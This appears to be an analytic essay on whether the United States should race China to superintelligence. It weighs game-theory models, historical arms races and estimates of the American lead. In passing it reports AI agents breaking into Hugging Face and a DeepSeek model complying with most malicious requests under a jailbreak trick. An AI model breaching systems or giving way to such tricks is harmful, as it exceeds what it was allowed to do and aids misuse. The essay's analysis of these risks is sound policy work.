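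Part of the Cato Institute chapter is out of date. It says that China could not dominate Asia, partly because China's economy was only about a third larger than Japan's, and it is now several times as large. The point that several of China's neighbours have nuclear weapons, or could build them, still holds. But the chapter is about what is safe for the United States, and it accepts that wars in Asia may follow an American withdrawal. A nuclear war between China and India would be a disaster for humanity even if no American took part. Primacy may therefore lower the risk for the world even if it is not in Americans' interest.

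### A world government

A dominant state leaves other states independent, so they can keep arming. Some writers think only a more complete kind of unity would end the danger. Nick Bostrom uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or an AI. It could stop arms races and enforce a ban on a dangerous technology everywhere, which no treaty among independent states can guarantee.

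In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Institute for Futures Studies, 2025), Jebari and Adler develop this into an argument that the risk of human extinction will eventually fall. They define a world system of governance as global institutions that make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority that people accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. A world state would qualify, and so would a close union of independent countries like the European Union.

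Proponents expect a system dominated by one state to reduce the risk of extinction in three ways. It would make war between great powers less likely, and they think only wars of that size could cause a nuclear winter severe enough to threaten extinction. It would also end the security competition that leads states to build dangerous things carelessly. The Soviet Union, for example, could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and one of its facilities accidentally released anthrax in 1979. Finally, it would help countries act together against pandemics or asteroids. Carl Sagan thought that a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the risk of extinction without trusted global institutions.

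Thorstad objects that unity would give leaders only a limited extra reason to care about everyone's survival. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit would come from states no longer fearing one another. Without that fear, states would stop doing many of the things that now put everyone at risk, whatever their leaders felt about humanity.

That is a good reply, but it does not show how much safer the world would be, and Jebari and Adler say that the size of the reduction is hard to predict. They also build part of their conclusion into their definition of a world system of governance, which excludes institutions that fail to reduce war. And they consider only extinction, although a world state could also lead to a permanent tyranny.

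Their argument gives even less support to those who want one country to win a race. The theories they rely on mostly describe slow change, through trade, shared institutions and the spread of democracy. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, whom they cite for the view that a world state is inevitable, guesses that it will take about 200 years. He also holds that people who are denied equal standing will struggle until they get it, so an order that one nation imposed on the rest would be unstable. Daniel Deudney, whom they also rely on, wants control over nuclear weapons divided among several authorities so that nobody can seize it all. There is still a strong case that ending great-power rivalry would make humanity safer, but it leaves open whether conquest or intimidation could end that rivalry for good.

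### Spending a lead on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner made the most influential argument that an American victory in AI would serve the whole world in a 2024 essay. He compared superintelligence with the technology that won the Gulf War of 1991. He estimated that the American-led coalition's equipment was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The ground war lasted 100 hours, and by his figures the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He thought superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than ten years, so a lead of one to three years would be just as decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

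Aschenbrenner's case about safety is more original. He expected a period of explosive progress in which AI systems would improve AI and humans might easily lose control. A country with a two-year lead could stop for six months during this period to check that its systems were safe and still be eighteen months ahead, or it could use much of its computing power for safety research. A country with a two-month lead could do neither. Once the United States was clearly going to win, Aschenbrenner wanted it to offer China a deal. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, and in return China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of dangerous technology. He had in mind the treaty system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons.

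Aschenbrenner rejected a treaty *before* victory because a few months' advantage might be decisive and either side could gain it by cheating. But a government that believes this will be afraid to give up six months of its lead, especially if it cannot be sure how far behind the rival is. The rival has a strong reason to sabotage the leader before it is too late, and Aschenbrenner expected the temptation to strike first to be "tremendous". The proposed deal has a similar weakness, because China would have to trust the promises of a country that could disarm it at will.

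Even so, Aschenbrenner is right that a developer with time to spare can do safety work that a developer in a close contest cannot, so the size of the lead is crucial. ChinaTalk's current estimate of six to seven months would be just enough for the pause he described. Having such a lead is a reason to keep it and use it well, which need not mean going faster.

### Why democracies want to lead

Anthropic made the case again in a May 2026 paper, with more emphasis on politics. Dictators have always depended on other people to watch, arrest and shoot their opponents, and those people sometimes refuse. AI could do these jobs without refusing. Anthropic says that the Chinese Communist Party already uses AI for censorship and repression, and that the countries that build the most capable systems will shape the rules for everybody else. It also argues that a close race would push companies to release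 models before testing them properly and make governments reluctant to regulate.

The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States and its allies are 12 to 24 months ahead, which gives them time to set standards and more influence over Beijing. In the other, Chinese companies are only a few months behind, and China puts AI to military and commercial use faster than its rivals. Anthropic thinks government policy this year will largely determine which one happens. It wants the United States to tighten chip controls, stop Chinese companies from training models on the output of American ones, and promote exports of American AI.

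Amodei, the head of the company, takes a similar position in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips, defence and economic benefits, and denies chips to adversaries. Countries could join if they accepted its standards, including a rejection of AI-powered repression, and he hopes the whole world will eventually join. He also wants legal limits on what democratic governments can do with AI, such as a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. His proposal is closer to the voluntary union that Jebari and Adler describe than to the dominance of one nation.

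Chip controls also differ from simply racing, because they are meant to lengthen the lead by slowing China down and do not require American companies to go any faster. Amodei's call in September for an industry-wide slowdown was therefore consistent with supporting them. In the earlier inequality, he hopes to raise the better actor's chance of winning without adding as much to C, the extra risk that the race creates, as racing would. Whether this works depends partly on how China reacts, since a government that believes others are trying to hold it down may compete harder.

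A lead of one or two years would delay AI-enabled repression inside China but not prevent it, unless democracies used the time to change what China could or would do. By Anthropic's own account, if American companies released a much more powerful model in 2028, China would have something similar by 2029 or 2030 even in the good scenario. The Communist Party could then use it to police its own people, and a less capable system might be enough for that. The argument that a lead would stop an authoritarian government from dominating *other* countries is stronger.

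The state that leads in capability does not necessarily lead in control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, belonged to an American company. As evidence of weaker Chinese safety practices, Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government evaluation, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This difference matters for misuse by criminals and terrorists, but it is little evidence of who could control a superintelligence.

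Anthropic, which makes this argument, sells AI models, and the policies it recommends would hold back its Chinese competitors and help it sell abroad. In its good scenario, Chinese companies compete for customers only in "a narrow group of autocracies". Its complaint that Chinese developers copy American models at a fraction of the cost concerns its own business as well as national security. This doesn't show that the argument is wrong, and the company also supports policies that could cost it money, including compulsory outside testing and a government power to block the release of dangerous models. But it has a financial reason to overrate the danger of a Chinese lead and underrate the danger of its own work, so its claims on both points need independent support.

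### What has to be true

All of these arguments fail if continued rivalry would be fairly safe, or if the worse race that people fear was never going to happen. Otherwise, the winner's advantage must still be large enough to make others stop competing, because a narrow lead gives them more reason to catch up. The advantage must also last long enough to justify the risk taken to gain it. The winner must use it against dangers that everyone shares, such as uncontrolled AI and engineered diseases, and not just to protect its own position. Other states must find the new order tolerable, or they will keep looking for a way to end the winner's dominance.

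Gentzel's condition that the better side should *remain* the better side may be the hardest to meet, because the people who start a race can't choose who will lead the country after it wins. Suppose, for illustration, that each American presidential election carries a 10% chance of bringing in a government that would abuse the country's dominance or abandon its safety policies. The chance of avoiding such a government is about 73% over three elections, but only 7% over the 25 elections in a century. Legal limits of the kind Amodei proposes could improve these odds. A country would be wise to adopt them before it wins, because a government that already dominates the world will have little reason to accept them.

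## Whether the rival would race anyway

Holding back does little harm unless the rival would race anyway, in which case it may do a great deal. In the earlier inequality, the rival's choice affects q, the better actor's chance of winning if it holds back. In the illustration there, that actor had an 80% chance of winning if it raced. Suppose holding back gives it a 60% chance if the rival races anyway and a 90% chance if the rival also holds back. If the rival is certain to race anyway, racing adds 20 percentage points to the better actor's chance of winning. If the rival is only two-thirds likely to race anyway, racing adds 10 points, and if it is one-third likely, racing adds nothing. Below one-third, racing makes the better actor *less* likely to win, because it brings in a competitor who would probably have stayed out.

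Advocates of racing have to show that a rival would keep going at nearly the same pace if others slowed down, and governments have misjudged their rivals badly before. Showing that the rival could build the technology, or even that it would like to have it, is not enough.

### The German bomb

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that extremely powerful bombs might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. The German army took up uranium research the next month. Germany still had some of the world's best physicists, and the scientists who pressed for an American bomb had good reason to fear a German one.

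Early in 1942 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late to affect the war, and it gave up control of the research. In June Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in the programme, briefed the armaments minister, Albert Speer, who then funded reactor research on a small scale. Speer later wrote that Germany had given up on building the bomb by that autumn. The United States, by contrast, set up the Manhattan Project in August. It spent about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak, while the German programme spent roughly 8 million Reichsmarks, or about $2 million.

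American leaders did not know how far behind Germany was until an intelligence mission called Alsos followed the Allied armies into Europe. In Strasbourg in November 1944, its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, read a German physicist's papers and concluded that Germany had no bomb and was nowhere near one. The Manhattan Project continued. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined it only to forestall Hitler, left around the end of the year, but almost everyone else stayed. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered, and dropped two on Japan in August.

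Starting the project was defensible, since nobody in 1941 could rule out a German bomb. But the project continued after that reason was gone, and it helped bring in another competitor. In April 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov wrote to Stalin that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, which he took as a sign of secret work on a bomb. Reports from Soviet spies also suggested such work. Stalin approved a small programme within a year and a crash programme after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Stalin would probably have wanted a bomb eventually, but the timing of his programme was largely a response to the American one.

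### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. American intelligence estimated in August 1958 that the Soviets had the technical and industrial capacity to field 100 such missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his campaign for president. By September 1961 American satellites had photographed much of the Soviet Union, and analysts estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers. The true figure was probably four, and the United States already had several dozen missiles.

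The analysts of 1958 had worked out what the Soviet Union could build, and many people mistook this for a forecast. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, tended to give the highest estimates. After the gap had vanished, the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and by the mid-1970s the Soviet Union had about 1,500 intercontinental missiles. Historians dispute how much of the Soviet buildup was a reaction to the American one. Robert McNamara, who oversaw the American buildup as defence secretary, said in 1967 that it had caused part of the Soviet buildup.

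Two misjudged rivals don't establish a general rule, and some rivals have raced anyway. In November 1969 the United States renounced biological weapons, and in 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its own programme, which produced the weaponised smallpox mentioned earlier. Ken Alibek, a senior official in that programme who defected in 1992, wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. A government needs evidence about the particular rival it faces, because it will start some races needlessly if it always assumes the worst and will sometimes be cheated if it always assumes the best.

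### China's plans and spending

China wants to lead in AI. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body, told officials to take AGI development and its risks seriously, although the Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI". Official plans since then have mostly been about using AI. The August 2025 "AI Plus" policy set targets of more than 70% adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but no target for AGI or superintelligence.

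China's known spending on AI is large but does not resemble a crash programme. In January 2025 the government set up a national AI fund of about 60 billion yuan, or $8 billion. A month later Alibaba promised about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in a single financial year. Chinese local governments, state banks and the armed forces also spend sums that outsiders cannot add up. A shortage of advanced chips limits what Chinese companies can buy, so the level of spending may reflect that limit more than China's intentions.

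Beijing's behaviour over chips is more revealing. In the summer of 2025, Washington let Nvidia resume sales of a chip designed for the Chinese market, and Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying it. A government that expected decisive superintelligence within a few years would have taken all the chips it could get. One that wanted its own chip industry and expected a long contest might discourage purchases, as China did. The United States has not behaved like a determined racer either. Rendall and colleagues point out that it has repeatedly loosened its export controls, for example by allowing conditional sales of Nvidia's more powerful H200 chips.

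The clearest evidence of Chinese interest in superintelligence comes from Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap towards it in September 2025. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) describes how the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited the roadmap as a reason why an American moratorium would help China. It is partly reassuring that the roadmap is a company's plan, not the government's, and that American executives say similar things. But companies competing for customers by building more capable systems could bring China to superintelligence without its government deciding to race, and the government could take over their work once it saw the military value.

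### An American story?

"The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2026 book chapter by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, examines the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence to secure lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues quote him as concluding that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that some of these people probably believe what they say, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

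Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, based on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, traces how technology companies spread the idea through newspaper advertisements, industry papers and congressional hearings. In an essay opposing AI safety regulation, for example, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance the greatest risk from AI. These companies stand to gain from lighter regulation, much as the air force stood to gain from a missile gap. Their interest is a good reason to check the claim, but it does not make it false. American executives also speak more freely than Chinese officials, so we would expect to hear more about a race from the American side even if both sides were racing.

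The best case against Ó hÉigeartaigh combines Wu's roadmap with what Chinese companies have already achieved. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cites a Stanford report's figure of only 2.7% for the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models. (The next section discusses how to measure the American lead.) A country with a real chance of winning has more reason to try, and it might try quietly. But 1958 showed that it is risky to infer a plan from a capability, and nobody has produced public evidence of a Chinese state programme to reach superintelligence first.

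Chinese reactions to Amodei's September 2026 call for a slowdown give some indication of how China might respond to restraint. Qi's article in the state-run *Global Times* presents the whole American debate as an argument about how best to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told the paper that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, warned against fear-mongering and "vicious competition", and called for countries to develop AI jointly. In the remarks Qi reports, Guo neither accepted nor rejected a slowdown.

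These reactions are weak evidence about whether China would accept a slowdown that bound both sides equally. Amodei's essay had also asked for tighter controls on chips for China, so people in Beijing could reasonably have read it as a request to fall further behind. It would also be odd for China to agree to the exchange of testing methods that Bessent described in November if it saw secrecy as the key to victory.

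The public evidence suggests that China is competing hard in AI but has not committed everything to superintelligence. It is less certain whether China would hold back if the United States did, and the answer may be changing. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls provoke Chinese countermeasures and a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. That would support the warning from Rendall and colleagues that the United States could provoke a race.

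### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma?

Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to explain when a state would race regardless of what its rival does. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) imagine two identical countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects risk, without knowing the other's choice. The country that builds AGI first gets a larger prize, and the other gets a smaller one. If they choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss, which stands for accidents, misuse and war.

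Racing against a rival that holds back is worthwhile if

(0.5 − x) × (first prize − second prize) > shared cost

Suppose the first prize is worth 10, the second is worth 2, x is 25%, and the shared cost is 1. The left-hand side is then 0.25 × 8 = 2, so racing has the higher expected payoff. The table gives the expected payoffs, with Country 1's first.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
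|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1 races** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, Country 1 and Country 2 each do better by racing whatever the other does, so each would race anyway. They end up with payoffs of 5 each, although they would have had 6 each if neither had raced.

The result changes if the shared cost rises to 3. Racing against a restrained rival now brings 5 instead of 6, so a country that expects its rival to hold back should hold back too. If it expects the rival to race, it should still race, because racing brings 3 and holding back brings only 1. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each country expects the other to do.

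The title of the RAND report may therefore mislead, since the report's model can produce either game. The model also assumes that one racer is enough to create all of the shared danger. Under that assumption, a country that joins a race already under way adds no further danger, so it always has a reason to join. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that countries might choose differently if a second racer made a catastrophe more likely.

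In another version of the model, the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. With a shared cost of 1, the temptation to race is worth 1. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country needs to earn only about 0.11 more per round from careful development than from racing to cancel that temptation. If the chance is 50%, it needs to earn 1 more. A government that thinks AGI is close will therefore be more inclined to race, even if it is wrong.

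Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is the second kind of game, which they call a trust dilemma. They grant advocates of racing that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. If so, the dangers of preventive war and loss of control become especially severe, and whoever controlled the system could also overthrow their own government. The assumptions used to justify racing therefore imply that it is extremely dangerous. If the rival does not understand the stakes, it is less likely to attack, but then there is no competitor to beat.

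Their payoffs, again with Country 1's first, are as follows.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Country 1 races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(The original prints the 0 and the 2 in the opposite order. Read in the usual way, that would make holding back the best choice even against a racer, which contradicts their text.)

How much a country must trust its rival before holding back depends heavily on the payoffs. With the payoffs above, it should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. In the RAND game with a shared cost of 3, it needs to be more than 67% sure. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still allow cooperation, but that is true only if governments think a race would be nearly as bad as Katzke and Futerman think it would be.

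They also describe a government that would race to ensure national survival. It thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that abstaining carries a 20% risk that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore chooses to build. If better intelligence or an inspected agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%, the same government would hold back.

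The trust dilemma depends on leaders taking the danger seriously. A president who thinks AI risk is a hoax will see almost no shared danger in racing, so he will believe he is in a prisoner's dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding existential risk to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation, but governments would have to believe in that risk for it to affect their decisions.

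### Four possible worlds

The preprint by Roussel and colleagues, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a halt to superintelligence, covers cases where one country is ahead. Each country either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses, which is safe but slower. Four outcomes are possible:

- **Safe Harmony:** both countries pause.
- **Preemption:** both race.
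- **Trust:** both would rather pause together than race together, but each will race if it expects the other to.
- **Subversion:** the front-runner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

Which of these worlds countries are in depends mainly on how bad they think losing control would be. The model expresses this as a ratio to the value of winning safely, so 2 means that losing control is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The model's formulas give the following ranges for that ratio. The first row assumes that the winner takes everything and that the stronger side is very likely to win.

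| | Preemption | Trust | Subversion | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even race | below 1.6 | 1.6–8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| Even race, winner's advantage 30% smaller | below 0.8 | 0.8–5.9 | never | above 5.9 |
| Even race, twice the technological uncertainty | below 0.8 | 0.8–2.2 | never | above 2.2 |
| Front-runner 90% likely to win if both do the same | below 1.0 | never | 1.0–3.7 | above 3.7 |

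As the perceived cost rises, an even contest moves from Preemption to Trust to Safe Harmony, while a lopsided one goes through Subversion instead of Trust. Countries stop racing at a lower perceived cost when victory is less valuable or less predictable. The New Indian Express notes that Trump's "whoever wins AI, wins" and Bessent's claim that nothing else would matter amount to assuming the largest possible advantage for the winner, which leaves the least room for agreement.

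The same column describes Amodei's essay as a plan for Subversion because the essay asks American companies to slow down while expecting China to keep going. The column argues that the laggard will stop when it fears catastrophe more, not when it has fewer chips. The formulas partly support this. As the front-runner's chance of winning rises from 50% to 90%, the cost at which the laggard would join a pause rises from 1.6 to 3.7. But chip controls can still lower the laggard's chance of winning if it races. A laggard with a 10% chance in an equal contest has a 33% chance if it races while the front-runner pauses, whereas one with a 1% chance in an equal contest has only a 4% chance.

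The preprint's 15% risk is an assumption based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. If racing carries only a 1% risk, the cost needed to escape Preemption in an even race rises from 1.6 to about 3.8. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's order on AI safety and the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Most of the evidence is also Western, and one can learn very little from it about what China's leaders fear, which one would need to know to place China in the table.

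### Telling the two kinds of rival apart

A rival that is racing in response to others speeds up after they do. The Soviet bomb programme, for example, became a crash programme only after Hiroshima. If Chinese spending on the largest AI systems jumped soon after each new American programme or set of controls, that would suggest a response. Steady growth whatever the United States did would suggest that China would race anyway, which would strengthen the case for racing.

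Openness is another useful sign, because a state seeking a decisive advantage would not give away its best work. According to a JPMorgan analysis quoted by Qi, two Chinese models released in the summer of 2026, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, came close to the American frontier and were free to download. If China's leading developers all stopped publishing, American analysts would have the kind of evidence that alarmed Flyorov in 1942. They should also watch whether Beijing takes scarce chips away from the businesses that AI Plus favours and pools them in one or two large projects. Speeches are much weaker evidence, as Khrushchev's boasts showed. Stockpiling chips is ambiguous, because either kind of rival would do it if it expected Washington to cut off supplies.

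The best test of whether a rival would race anyway is a limited act of restraint that the rival can see and the restrained side can reverse. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as others did not. On 5 August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. The treaty left out underground tests, which, as The New Indian Express points out, countries could not detect from a distance. For AI, the nearest equivalent might be a limit on building the largest data centres, which Katzke and Futerman think other states could easily observe. If China could not see an American pause, Washington would learn nothing from it about how China responds to restraint.

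## Whether a lead can be won, kept and used

Even if a rival is certain to race, beating it does not by itself make anyone safer. The winner must be far enough ahead to do something the rival cannot prevent, stay ahead long enough to do it, and be willing to do it. The United States had such a lead between July 1945 and August 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb. It did not stop the Soviet programme, for reasons that also matter in a race for AI.

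### How large the lead is

For most of its four-year lead, the United States had very few bombs. Figures declassified by the Department of Energy (1993) show 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. The table in Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* has higher numbers, rising from 6 to 235, but the pattern is similar. In April 1947 none of the bombs was fully assembled.

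The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs but still could not be sure of protecting its allies, because the Soviet Union had a huge army in the middle of Europe. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell discussed this with professional strategists and reported their views in a 1948 letter (*BRACERS Record Detail for 85852*). They thought that neither air power nor atomic bombs could stop the Soviets from overrunning Western Europe as far as the Straits of Dover. Russell added that the West would at first have to drop its atomic bombs on Western Europe, because Russia would be out of reach.

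People who measure the American lead in AI get different answers, partly because they measure different things. The 2.7% performance gap that Qi cited is a poor guide to how long the lead is in time. If two models both score close to 100% on a test, the gap between them will be small even if one is much better at harder work. ChinaTalk's estimate of six to seven months is more useful because it is in units of time. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a blog post from November 2025, starts from chips instead. It estimates that the United States has about ten times as much computing power as China and converts that into a lead of one to two years.

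The conversion works as follows. If the leader has R times as much computing power as its rival, and both grow by a factor of g each year, the rival will reach the leader's present level in

log R / log g years

Astral Codex Ten's figures imply that the annual growth factor, g, is between 3 and 10. If it is 4, a tenfold advantage in computing power gives a lead of about 20 months. Doubling or halving that advantage changes the lead by only six months, and a three-year lead would require 64 times as much computing power as China has. Chip controls can therefore lengthen a lead, but each extra month requires a larger increase in the advantage than the last.

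ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not learn from American models, which is within the range that Astral Codex Ten derives from chips alone. If both are roughly right, Chinese companies are making up about half of the lag that their chip shortage would otherwise cause. The two estimates come from different years and use different methods, so their agreement may be a coincidence.

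A lead in models is also not the same as a lead in power. Astral Codex Ten expects China to do best in applications, because it is already ahead in most advanced manufacturing and can override objections at home. On this account, China is willing to stay a year or two behind in models while it develops its own chips, which it expects will take ten years. Meanwhile, it wants to put its less capable AI into factories, robots, drones and missiles faster than the United States does. A weaker Chinese model that guides weapons might then be worth more in a war than an American one that mostly answers questions in a data centre.

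### Whether any lead could be decisive

In a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz separates the claim that some AI could give a state a decisive strategic advantage from the claim that the United States can build it soon enough to justify a race. Mateusz also points out that a state can be far stronger than its opponents and still not get its way, as the United States found in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. American forces took Baghdad in three weeks in 2003 and then spent years failing to create the order they wanted. Destroying a rival's AI programme might also be quick, but making sure that nobody rebuilt it would be a longer and less certain task.

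In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon explains why he doubts that AI would give a country a decisive advantage. Nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. To take that ability away from an opponent, AI would have to let a country destroy the opponent's whole arsenal in a first strike or stop nearly every weapon the opponent sent in reply. Fearon thinks neither is likely.

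A first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment, using a system that nobody could test under real conditions. Suppose a country has 200 hidden weapons and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker destroys them all only 13% of the time. Even with a 99.9% chance for each, at least one weapon survives in 18% of attacks, and one is enough to destroy a city. The defender can lower the attacker's odds further with decoys.

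A cyberattack on the enemy's command system might avoid this arithmetic, because it could disable every weapon at once. Fearon argues that governments can isolate these systems from outside networks much more thoroughly than they do now, and can use printed tables of random codes. He also expects that the damage would usually be temporary, so the attacker would still have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered.

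Missile defence has similar problems. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and nuclear weapons can be delivered by other means. Russia, worried about American defences, has developed Poseidon, a long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo. Fearon notes that smugglers get large quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and that a frightened government might hide small bombs in its rival's territory in the same way.

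Economic growth would not necessarily bring dominance either, even if AI made the American economy several times larger and the United States could build far more weapons than anybody else. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy, 7% of America's population and 2% of China's, but is quite secure against invasion because it has nuclear weapons. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A poorer country can outbid a richer one if it cares more about what is at stake, as a government fighting for its survival usually will.

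These arguments are persuasive about conquest but less persuasive about anything short of it. Fearon accepts that AI might help a country seize disputed territory, and that one-sided success in cyberwarfare could greatly but temporarily strengthen its conventional forces. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash an enemy's leaders, though he thinks such an AI would create problems much worse than a lost nuclear deterrent. His countermeasures also take time. A country can deploy decoys fairly quickly, but a new class of submarine takes many years, and Aschenbrenner's argument requires only that the leading country be unstoppable before the countermeasures are ready.

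Even then, the leader would have to risk its own cities on a plan it could never rehearse. That makes a deliberate first strike unlikely, though a rival that feared one might act first. Some of the countermeasures are themselves frightening, such as bombs hidden in foreign cities or missiles that nobody can call back after launch. If Fearon is right that they would work, the race brings its winner little military benefit and leaves everyone with more dangerous weapons. He also thinks AI's greatest threat to security is that it will help terrorists and small groups make weapons such as engineered diseases. An American lead over China would do little to prevent that.

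Governments' beliefs about the advantage may matter as much as whether it exists. In exercises described in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive American response. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the expectation of an overwhelming and lasting advantage drives an all-out race. They propose making the AI industry more resilient instead, so that a country has less to fear from coming second.

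### How fast a lead erodes

The United States did not know how long its nuclear monopoly would last. The dates in the table come from *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005).

| Date of CIA estimate | When it expected a Soviet bomb | Time left until the actual test |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | Between 1950 and 1953 | 34 months |
| December 1947 | Probably not before 1953, almost certainly not before 1951 | 20 months |
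| July 1948 | Most probably mid-1953, at the earliest mid-1950 | 14 months |
| 24 August 1949 | The same | 5 days |

Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* reports that CIA analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb three weeks after the first Soviet test, and three days before President Truman announced it. American intelligence had underestimated Soviet progress on the bomb, although it would later overestimate Soviet missile strength and see a missile gap that didn't exist.

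Much of the error came from overconfidence in a blockade. The United States and Britain had bought up the known sources of high-grade uranium ore, which was at least 50% uranium, and from 1946 Western governments restricted exports of equipment that might help to process it. The Soviets had to use ore that was often only 1% or 2% uranium. The CIA's analysts relied on geological surveys from before the war and did not know about usable deposits in the Urals. They trusted these surveys even though a source in an East German chemical plant reported that it was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was to make uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of it.

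The shortage of good ore probably slowed the Soviet Union down. But the policy also led the people who were supposed to measure the lead to overestimate it. Officials who restrict chip sales to China could make the same mistake if they treat the controls as evidence of how far behind China is.

The CIA also underestimated how quickly the Soviet arsenal would grow after the first test. In its *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, it expected no more than 50 Soviet bombs by 1955, even if the first came in 1950. Later estimates put the number at about 200. In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Norris (2013) reviews later American advances, including the hydrogen bomb, smaller warheads and more accurate missiles, and finds that the Soviet Union eventually matched every one.

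Steury lists several things that helped the Soviets catch up: spies, captured German scientists, information that the United States published after the war, and the certainty that a bomb would work. All have close equivalents in AI. Rivals can imitate a model once they have seen it, or copy some of its abilities by training their own models on its answers (distillation). Some developers publish their methods or make finished models free to download. Spies and hackers can steal what developers keep secret. According to Astral Codex Ten, most advances in the United States or China soon spread to the other country or get stolen, and China will probably smuggle chips as well.

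An AI lead is easier to lose to theft than the American nuclear lead was. Soviet spies brought home a bomb design, but the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. Someone who steals a trained AI model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. The theft could close much of the gap almost immediately, though a shortage of chips would limit how many copies the thief could run.

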